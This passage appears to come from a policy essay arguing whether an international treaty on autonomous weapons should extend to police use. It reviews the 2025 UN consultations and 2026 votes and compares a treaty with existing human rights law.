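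The convention applies to armed conflict, and its amended first article excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. But the same article lets later protocols set their own scope, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could cover policing.

### The New York consultations

Officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen that have not joined the Geneva convention, attended the UN General Assembly's informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. The Assembly had asked for the consultations to include matters that the Geneva group might not have discussed in detail. Algeria said that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life by removing human judgement from decisions to kill, and El Salvador and Ireland voiced similar concerns. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, reports that participants also discussed policing, border enforcement and the danger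 to migrants and minorities. A few delegations answered that states need only apply the existing law of war faithfully, but this does not address policing. Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that a process outside the Geneva group would be a step backwards.

The meeting had no power to draft rules. In its resolution of 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, but it left the drafting to the talks in Geneva. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, so it could start its own talks, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty, and no single country could block them.

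### Would a treaty improve on existing law?

The case for relying on existing law is stronger in policing than in war, although governments that oppose new rules have argued mainly about war. The right to life already binds nearly every state, and it is stricter than anything the Geneva group is likely to agree on. It also covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, whereas a treaty's definition could become outdated. A treaty might even weaken this protection if it followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans tear gas as a method of warfare but expressly allows police to use it. A similar law enforcement exception for autonomous weapons would give governments a text to cite in favour of police drones.

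The main weakness of existing law is that it works slowly and after the fact. The European Court condemned the Bulgarian regulations on fugitive soldiers nine years after the two conscripts had died. A treaty could require tests, records and independent investigations before anyone used a weapon. It could forbid making and selling a weapon as well as using it, so the victim of an exported drone would not have to prove that the seller had jurisdiction over him. A ban that applied in peace and war would remove much of a government's incentive to call a crime wave an armed conflict. The treaty could also oblige states to punish violations, as article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention does, which would narrow the accountability gap.

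Amnesty International (2024) considers the problems of using these weapons in law enforcement "ultimately unresolvable", so it would want a ban, not only safeguards. The case for a treaty does not depend on that view, because someone who thinks police could lawfully use an autonomous weapon against an active gunman has just as much reason to want common rules on testing and evidence.

A treaty that covers policing would be better than existing law alone, provided it does not lower the standard. The most useful rule would be the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by the presence of a person, if it applied at all times. If the Geneva group's text covers only war, it should at least say that it leaves human rights law unaffected, so that nobody can read the omission of policing as permission.

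Work on rules for police use of autonomous weapons can proceed before the Geneva group reports in 2028. Stop Killer Robots argues that action under human rights law should accompany action under the law of war, and Heyns warned in 2016 that there would be a gap in protection if the UN Human Rights Council ignored these weapons in domestic policing. The UN human rights office could issue guidance on autonomous weapons before then, as it did on less-lethal weapons in 2020. Even non-binding guidance can influence courts, as the Basic Principles have.
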